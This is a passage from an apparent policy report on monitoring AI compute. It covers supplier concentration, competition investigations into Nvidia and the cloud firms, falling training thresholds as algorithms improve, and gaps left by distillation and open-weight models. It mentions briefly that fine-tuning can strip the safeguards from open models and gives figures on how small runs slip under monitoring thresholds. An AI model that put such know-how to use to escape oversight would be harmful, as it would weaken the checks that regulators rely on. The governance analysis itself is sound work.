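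Large American technology firms often reply that only they have the resources to compete with China. Corrigan concedes this has some merit, but he thinks protection would make them complacent. If a few firms all build the same kind of model, they may share the same weaknesses and miss the same breakthroughs. He doesn't want as many firms as possible either, because he cites research in which competition first increases innovation, then reduces it when profits become too thin to pay for risky projects.

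Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Using the shares of computing power that the five big chip designers shipped in late 2025, the score for chip design is:

65.5² + 22² + 5² + 5² + 3² ≈ 4,800

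For general cloud services, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* puts Amazon's share of the world market at 28 per cent, Microsoft's at 21 and Google's at 14. These shares contribute about 1,400 points, and the other providers can add fewer than 500 if none is bigger than Google. Cloud services are therefore near the line, while chip design is far above it. Authorities have still pursued the cloud companies, largely because customers find it hard to leave them.

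### Recent findings in Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied cloud services for almost two years. Its *Cloud services market investigation* ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", which would have allowed binding rules on their conduct. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*, the CMA found that AI had little influence on cloud competition so far, but expected this to change because cloud companies and model developers work so closely together.

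In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue the cloud investigations for now, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise. The board chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead, because the software's licences may restrict competition in the cloud, as Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* explains. Amazon and Microsoft promised to change their egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and to make their services work better with others. Tech Policy Press notes that these promises are not binding.

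The EU has gone further. The European Commission's preliminary position is that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Under that law, a gatekeeper is a platform that businesses depend on to reach their customers, and the designation carries no duty to vet anyone. The Commission found high switching costs and said that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud. Amazon answered that it faces "healthy competition" (ITPro, *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*). At the end of November, the final decision was still a few weeks away.

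Microsoft complains that the Commission is ignoring Google's growing cloud business. The complaint is self-interested, but it has some merit for AI because Google owns more AI compute than any other company. The EU's new obligations would make it easier for customers to switch clouds or use several at once. That is good for competition, but each operator would hold a smaller part of a customer's records.

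The US Justice Department has been looking into Nvidia since the Biden administration. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cites two people familiar with the inquiry. They say officials have asked whether Nvidia offered bigger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and another line of processors. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, to harm rivals. The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking competition law, and the inquiry may lead to no action.

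How Nvidia allocates its chips matters for compute monitoring because a safety regulator would want the company to turn away dangerous customers. Giving Nvidia more grounds for refusing a sale would make it easier for the company to disguise a commercial refusal as a safety decision. The regulator would need to see the reasons for each refusal and give the customer a way to appeal.

### Where competition and monitoring want the same thing

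The two policies conflict over the number of suppliers, but both would work better if suppliers did not compete with their customers. Belfield describes Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to many of Nvidia's rivals. The European Commission feared that those rivals would stop sharing sensitive information with Arm once Nvidia owned it. Anthropic has the same reason to be wary of renting computing power from SpaceX, which is also a competitor.

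Belfield argues that compute suits competition law because regulators can measure it and split it up. One of the remedies he mentions would divide a cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres. If a court did this to Google, the result might be two companies that each train models on their own chips. If the court instead separated Google's data centres from its AI laboratory, the laboratory would have to rent its chips from an independent company, which could report on it. The British promises and the EU's expected duties are much milder than either kind of breakup.

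### Political influence

The government can't easily punish a firm it relies on for information. Corrigan notes that the US Defense Department gets worse terms when it has few contractors. BIS would have a similar problem with Nvidia. The agency could threaten to withhold export licences, but withholding them would deprive America's allies of most of their AI chips.

Nvidia also increased its lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and went from four lobbyists to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Three people told CBS that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day to senior officials, among them the commerce secretary, whose department includes BIS.

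In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, and a proposal to give American buyers priority for AI chips was dropped from the defence bill. Weeks later the administration allowed H200 sales to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in the sales it was supposed to control. This account comes from *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, adds that Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. The title refers to Huang's return as chief executive on 23 November, after he resigned earlier that month.

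None of this proves that the money or the meetings changed a decision. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* reports that Teter asked Commerce investigators about the Megaspeed case in August 2025, but that the New York Times found no evidence that Nvidia influenced the outcome. Nvidia's lobbying also failed to stop the remote-access rule. Most of the lobbying was about selling chips to China, so Nvidia would probably have done it without any monitoring duties. Still, a government that made Nvidia its main source of information about AI would increase the company's already considerable influence.

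The same concern applies to the cloud companies. Tech Policy Press reports that some smaller providers told the CMA that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants.

### Single points of failure

Most of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If a war or blockade stopped them, the rest of the world would lose most of its new AI chips, while SMIC could keep producing on the Chinese mainland. Huawei's share of the new computing power from the five big chip designers would rise from about 3 per cent to nearly 100, and stay there until Samsung and Intel could take over some of TSMC's orders. The supply chain that foreign regulators can monitor is therefore more fragile than China's.

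Governments can reduce this risk without adding suppliers by having TSMC build fabs outside Taiwan, and a fab in Arizona is as easy to include in a register as one in Taiwan. But a second manufacturer would also protect against problems within TSMC, and monitoring one more large firm would add little to a regulator's work.

Monitoring software can also create a single point of failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies, which Corrigan treats as a warning about relying on one supplier. Nvidia's location software likewise runs on every server it monitors. As long as it only reads data, an error should do little more than leave regulators without some reports. If chips needed a regular signal from Nvidia or a government to keep running, as they would under some licensing proposals, an error could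 shut down AI services in many countries at once.

### Do restrictions shorten a chokepoint's life?

When a country can't buy from the dominant supplier, its companies have to buy from a rival, and their purchases fund that rival's next generation of products. Huang told Congress on 1 December that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market, according to The Business Times, which calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. The argument isn't wrong just because Nvidia would profit if Congress agreed.

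US export controls can't have caused China's programme to replace foreign chips, because the programme began well before them. China set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025. Huawei presented its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, the year before Washington put it on the trade blacklist. SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips by mid-2022, a few months before the broad controls of October 2022, although Washington had restricted sales to SMIC since 2020.

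They did change who makes the chips and who buys them. Huawei had to move its Ascend processors from TSMC to SMIC, and the November 2026 rule will push other Chinese designers the same way. Tencent lost its Oracle contract, so it now has more reason to buy Chinese chips too. Chinese chipmakers can survive for a long time with worse products if they have guaranteed customers.

The controls have also slowed that industry, which is short of advanced chipmaking machines and memory. Their net effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. A ban on chip sales probably helps the industry by increasing demand for Chinese chips, while a ban on chipmaking machines probably holds it back by limiting how many chips Chinese fabs can make. If the aim is to preserve the chokepoint, the machine controls are the better choice.

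Monitoring should do less damage than either, because customers who have to identify themselves can still buy. How much less depends on how much they trust the regulator. Europe, which can buy Nvidia chips freely, is also trying to reduce its dependence. ITPro reports that the European Commission presented a "technological sovereignty" package in June 2026 that covers AI, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. Support for such plans would surely grow if American officials gained the power to switch off chips abroad.

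### Few suppliers or known suppliers?

More than 4,000 American banks have to follow the Bank Secrecy Act. They don't always comply well, but the government didn't have to limit the number of banks to regulate them. A law on compute could likewise require every company that controls more than a set amount of AI computing power to register, check its customers and keep records in a common format. It would cover companies that use all their chips themselves, and any new supplier could enter the market by registering.

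The size of large training runs limits how many firms would have to register. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s for 90 days, so suppose that is the cut-off. About a dozen owners hold 80 per cent of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, which leaves 4 million for everyone else:

4,000,000 ÷ 39,000 ≈ 103

At most about 115 companies worldwide could have been above the cut-off at the end of 2025, and probably far fewer were. At the EU's cut-off, which is ten times lower, the maximum would be about 1,000. Both figures will rise with the world's stock of chips unless the cut-offs rise too.

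As the number of suppliers grows, refusal becomes unreliable much faster than reporting does. Suppose each supplier has a 95 per cent chance of correctly refusing a dangerous customer, independently of the others. With three suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95³, or 86 per cent. With twenty, it is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. But if one supplier in twenty fails to report, the regulator loses only that supplier's share of the information.

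A common list of barred customers would make refusals more consistent. As with shared customer data, the government would have to draw up the list so that suppliers don't risk breaking competition law. Belfield even includes possible agreements on hardware security among the subjects competition authorities might examine.

The law would also have to keep registration from becoming a barrier to entry. Nvidia and Google, for example, are on BIS's list of approved chip designers, while a new Israeli designer has to ask for permission. Belfield wrote in 2023 that export controls had already made it harder to enter the chip business. A register open to any company willing to identify itself and keep records would do less harm than one that lets officials choose which companies to admit.

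However, identifying a supplier doesn't help regulators if they can't compel it to share its records. Huawei and SMIC are well known, but only the Chinese government can order them to hand over their records. A shared monitoring scheme would therefore need little more than some extra inspections to cover a new chip or cloud company in Europe, Japan or South Korea, but it couldn't monitor the computing power supplied by a new Chinese company unless Beijing joined.

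## How fast does algorithmic progress put capable models below the monitored scale?

According to published estimates, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 a year. At those rates, if a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, another developer could reach it with 10^25 FLOP seven months to two years from now. A regulator can lower its threshold to keep up, but every tenfold cut could bring about ten times as many chip owners under the rules.

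Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given capability requires. Developers improve it with better network designs, training methods and data. If efficiency improves g-fold each year and a capability costs C today, then after t years it costs:

C / g^t

At g = 3, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP now will require a third of that in a year and a ninth in two years. The formula assumes that g stays constant over time and is the same for small and large models, and both assumptions are doubtful.

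### How researchers estimate the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a language model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8× reduction a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a reduction of between 5.3× and 1.8× a year.

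Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the paper's authors, gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data. It also describes a weakness in the statistical model, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. Still, other estimates are close to 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 3× from a study of falling AI prices.

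Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6×. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. To find out what compute alone contributes, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share the same methods and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 to the score. Better methods, meanwhile, added about 0.30 a year to the scores of the best models. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much:

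10^(0.30 / 0.39) ≈ 6

The calculation depends on only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, and the authors don't know why the estimates differ. Their full range is 1× (no progress) to 50× a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) looks more narrowly at how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worries about catastrophic risks from AI. He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median across the levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels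 he trusted was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

Estimates for single capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The 30,000× estimate starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less, and nobody thinks a week of research explains the difference. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that Scher's results depended largely on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Shah withdrew the objection after Scher excluded both and got 16× and 44×. Shah still thinks the method overstates the rate but agrees that 3× is too low for catching up with an existing model.

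### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pretraining, with data through 2023. The later studies include some gains from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. This makes a model more capable with little extra training compute, but each answer then takes more compute, so part of the reduction in training compute is a shift to inference. Developers also tune newer models to popular benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is.

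Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained on such outputs where they could identify them, while Scher included them. Scher's choice is better for estimating how soon somebody else could build a dangerous model, because a small developer will use whatever help it can get.

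The formula's biggest problem may be its assumption that g doesn't depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods and compared the compute they needed. Most improvements saved the same modest proportion of compute at every size. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8× to 29× as the models got better. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the advantage was about 350×.

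Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 totalled 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help large models more than small ones. For someone training at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount, the total gain might have been only 20×, less than hardware progress over a decade.

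This matters for forecasts because developers have already switched to Transformers. Suppose a laboratory trains larger Transformers every year without changing its methods. Its efficiency seems to improve each year when measured against an LSTM of equal ability, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. But matching last year's Transformer still takes as much compute as before. A high g measured against old methods therefore doesn't guarantee that today's capabilities will need less compute in the future.

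There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the results were extrapolated to runs roughly 100,000 times larger. Second, Scher's models date from 2023 onwards, long after the switch to Transformers, yet the compute needed to match them still fell quickly. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute.

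Better data probably explains much of the recent fall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and public training data from 2019 with those from recent years. They found that data accounted for more of the improvement, though they warn against concluding that design work was unimportant. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data in their experiments.

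Epoch AI's newsletter estimates about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an interval of 2× to 200×. About 10× seems a sensible middle value for catching up, but a policy that works only at that rate would be risky.

### From 10^26 FLOP to a few hundred chips

The time for the required training compute to fall tenfold is log 10 divided by log g. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Its last column gives the time until a single H100, running at a third of its full speed, could do the training in 90 days.

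| Efficiency gain per year | Cost falls to 10^25 | Cost falls to 10^24 | One H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 9.6 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.9 years |
| 16× | 10 months | 20 months | 3.8 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months | 2.6 years |

The last column gives an idea of when Barnett's limiting case might arrive, in which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He writes that control through compute would probably become infeasible at that point. The column is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether these rates can continue for so long or at such small scales.

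A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 390 H100s for 90 days. The US remote-access rule lets a data centre rent Chinese companies the equivalent of 758 H100s without a licence, and at 40 per cent utilisation those chips could finish the run in 39 days. The limit is strict today, but if algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability 16-fold a year, then within two years a Chinese company could stay under the limit and still reproduce a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

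Chips also get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study that found the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4× a year. If algorithmic efficiency also improves 3× a year, the dollar cost of a capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year and drops tenfold in 19 months instead of 25. If efficiency improves 60× a year, cheaper chips bring the tenfold drop forward by only about two weeks.

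Cheaper chips let more people afford a large training run, but they don't move a model below a compute threshold, because a run of 10^25 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP on any hardware. The same run also takes fewer of the newer chips and less electricity, so a search for large buildings and power lines would miss more training runs.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget produces a more capable model, which helps the biggest spenders too. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data.

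Suppose three developers can use 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, and a dangerous capability currently needs 3 × 10^26. If efficiency improves 3× a year and each developer's compute stays the same, the largest reaches the capability in one year, the second in a little over five, and the third in more than nine. By the time the second reaches it, the largest has had four more years of progress and has capabilities that nobody else can reach.

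Real compute budgets don't stay constant, and this probably widens the gap. A developer with constant compute would gain about 0.3 a year from better methods on the capability score of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The best models have gained 0.55 a year because their developers have also used more compute. Leading companies have also become more secretive about their methods. But if a leader publishes its model's parameters or a thief steals them, others get the capability at once without training anything.

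Pilz and colleagues conclude that the companies that spend the most will usually encounter new dangers first. Regulators who watch only those few companies would then see most of the severe dangers early and have what the paper calls a "critical period" before the same capability spreads. During that period, they could require tests, share the findings, and tighten controls on other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The companies could use their stronger models for defence, such as finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

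How useful this is depends on how long the period lasts. By the estimates above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in seven months to two years, and one with a hundredth in one to four years. That isn't long for a government. After visiting Megaspeed, BIS took 17 months to put that one company on its blacklist. Some of the period may also pass before anyone notices the danger, because developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

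Pilz and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to this argument. A specialised model can be dangerous without much compute. They suggest that a model that predicts how viruses interact with their hosts might help someone design a weapon, and the first version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. In biology, attack may also be so much easier than defence that a better model doesn't help the defender enough. And if a capability has a natural ceiling, smaller developers eventually catch up with the leaders.

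### What happens when the threshold falls

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. The table gives the number of H100s that a 90-day run needs at each threshold, and their total price at $35,000 each. The last column gives the largest number of owners who could have held that many H100s at the end of 2025, though the true numbers are surely lower. It extends the earlier estimates for 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP to 10^24.

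| Threshold | H100s needed | Price of the chips | Most owners possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | $1.4 billion | 115 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | $140 million | 1,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 | $14 million | 10,000 |

At 10^26 FLOP, monitoring suppliers makes sense because few organisations can spend more than a billion dollars on chips. Most developers have to rent them, and large operators have records of what they rented. At 10^24 FLOP, a start-up or a university department can buy the whole cluster and be its own supplier. There may then be nearly as many suppliers to monitor as developers, which would remove the main advantage of monitoring compute. Most of those monitored would also be doing nothing dangerous.

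Long before that, officials will want to raise the threshold instead. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and they warn that the growing number could strain regulators and burden developers. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models to manage and still miss some dangerous ones. Raising it along with the largest training runs keeps the workload manageable but lets more dangerous models go unmonitored.

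A threshold could instead use effective compute, which is the compute a developer actually used multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since some base year. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call this a highly promising measure, but someone has to supply the efficiency figure. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP would mean 1.1 × 10^25 actual FLOP if efficiency had improved 3× a year, and 2.8 × 10^22 if it had improved 60× a year. A cloud operator can't determine the improvement from its records, because it depends on the customer's methods and data.

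Barnett's plan for an international limit on AI development goes further and restricts the research itself. Governments would track the people able to advance the field and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks they are few enough for this to be possible, but admits that they could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the research would make such restrictions far less effective. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if the most important methods show their value only in large runs, limits on large runs would also make those methods harder to discover, and thresholds would erode more slowly.

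### Does training compute predict risk?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a more basic objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that training compute is a poor guide to a model's risk. There is good evidence for at least part of this. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Capability also isn't the same as risk. Pilz and colleagues note that a model's accuracy at its training task improves smoothly with compute, but new practical abilities can appear suddenly and are harder to predict.

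Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of the criticism. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", but argues that a threshold only selects the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler also describe compute thresholds as one tool among many, and see thresholds based on tested capabilities as a supplement. Compute is useful at this first stage because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

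This reply works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, because a false alarm means only some paperwork and a round of tests for the developer. It is much weaker for small models that turn out to be dangerous. Nobody has to test a model below the threshold, so the tests that were supposed to correct the filter's mistakes never happen. As efficiency improves, more of those mistakes will be dangerous models that the filter missed.

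## What do distillation, open weights and heavier use of inference leave unmonitored?

A company can get a capable AI model without a training run large enough for chip monitors to notice. It can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters. Or it can make a smaller model more capable by using more computing power for inference, the process of producing each answer. Chip and cloud records show little about distillation or downloads, and they show heavy inference only when it happens on a large scale.

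### How a student model learns from a teacher

Suppose a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, to multiply 17 by 24. The teacher writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce that text in response to the same question. After thousands of these, the student also applies the method to numbers that weren't in the examples. Training the student this way takes far less computing power than training the teacher did.

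Distillation can take very little compute. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 27 to 50 per cent. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, it used about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold.

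The student model benefited from earlier training runs. Alibaba had already used far more compute to train Qwen2.5-32B, and Google had used its own to train Gemini. A regulator who measured only the last 26 minutes of training would miss the compute used for both.

A student model may also match its teacher only on the tasks it copied. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that foreign companies could use distillation to release models that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost", in the words of ASIS International. That is a weaker claim than that the models are equally good.

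### The accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation is legal and common. Leading laboratories distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, but most forbid competitors to distil those models.

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to ChatGPT's level but had needed less computing power. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

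Eleven days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Abilities it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
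| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. DeepSeek accounted for under 1 per cent of the total, but that was still 150 times as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions.

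The US government joined in the accusations in July, when the White House science office said Moonshot had used data from Claude to improve its Kimi K3 model. Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.ai). The agencies alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of words, from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale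 AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of trying to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The campaign allegedly began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but couldn't tell whether the rest belonged to the same group. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the requests helped Moonshot train Kimi K3. But Moonshot released that model on 16 July, so requests made on the busiest days couldn't have helped train it.

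Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people also accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission. Those accusations have no bearing on whether the Chinese companies copied anything.

### What outsiders could check

Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers' own records. Anthropic has published totals and a general description of how it traced the accounts, but not the records.

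The best independent check looks at how the accused companies' models write. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the developer behind each text. The three most accurate, two from Anthropic and one from Google, attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Anthropic's Claude.

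A detector might name Claude whenever it doesn't recognise a model. Two of the three detectors had also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, so Desai and colleagues compared the reasons the detectors gave. The detectors found Claude's habits, such as dry wit, much more often in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 than in earlier models from the same companies. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same change. The researchers call these results "consistent with" reports of distillation, which seems about right, since a model could also pick up some of Claude's style from Claude's writing on the web.

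The results don't fit every allegation. MiniMax had by far the most exchanges in Anthropic's February list, yet the detectors classified most texts by its M3 model as the work of OpenAI's GPT and found few or no signs of Claude. Perhaps a model that learned to code from Claude doesn't show it when writing short stories. The test also can't show how much of a model's ability came from a teacher model.

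The clearest confirmation concerns an American company. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

### Who can see the copying

Suppose one student model with 100 billion parameters had learned from all 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation, at 5,000 tokens each. That makes 8 × 10^10 tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

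6 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^10 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

This amount of compute is a two-hundredth of the EU's threshold, and 390 H100s could supply it in four or five days. The student's cloud operator would see a small, ordinary job. The teacher's cloud operator would see slightly more inference than usual, which would be hard to notice at a company like OpenAI, with about a billion users.

Only the developer of the copied model sees the questions and the accounts they come from. Anthropic says it found MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, Anthropic knew that a competitor was training a model and which skills the competitor wanted, which no chip seller could have told a regulator.

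A regulator who wants to know about distillation therefore needs reports from developers. Developers have an interest in accusing others of it, since an accusation damages a competitor and may lead to policies they favour. Anthropic, for instance, argues that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, because large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips. This is partly right, although the copying itself needs very few chips. The student needs a good model to start from, and DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to grade answers for further training, which would have needed chips too.

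Developers can also miss misuse of their models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that the leading American companies detect and prevent it "with mixed success", because strict checks make a product harder to use. A regulator would probably want the right to inspect the companies' records rather than wait for them to report misuse.

### Open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train anything. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold such a model, and two standard eight-chip servers leave some room to spare. At $35,000 each, the 16 chips cost $560,000. The US remote-access rule lets a data centre rent 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, which is enough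 to run 47 copies at once.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also change them. *Beyond Training* notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove the safeguards inside a model. A cloud operator might still notice the user, but only if the user rents computing power from it.

Barnett thinks that losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse, but releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. After such a release, governments would have to find and monitor even the small clusters that could run the model. He thinks preventing its training would be far cheaper.

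Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. The gap seems to vary a lot by task. In one of Desai and colleagues' tests, models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text and which had come up with its ideas. The best closed model got both answers right 91 per cent of the time and the best open model 63 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 2025 (59 per cent). For hacking, the gap may be much smaller. Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

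A cloud operator might report a large training run on the day it ends, and the developer might then test the model for two months before releasing it as a closed product. If an open model catches up four months after that release, the regulator has six months from the report until anyone with 16 chips can have the same capability. The report gives only the size of the run, so someone has to test the model's capabilities in that time. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might need seven months to two years to catch up by training its own model, so an open release can shorten its wait considerably.

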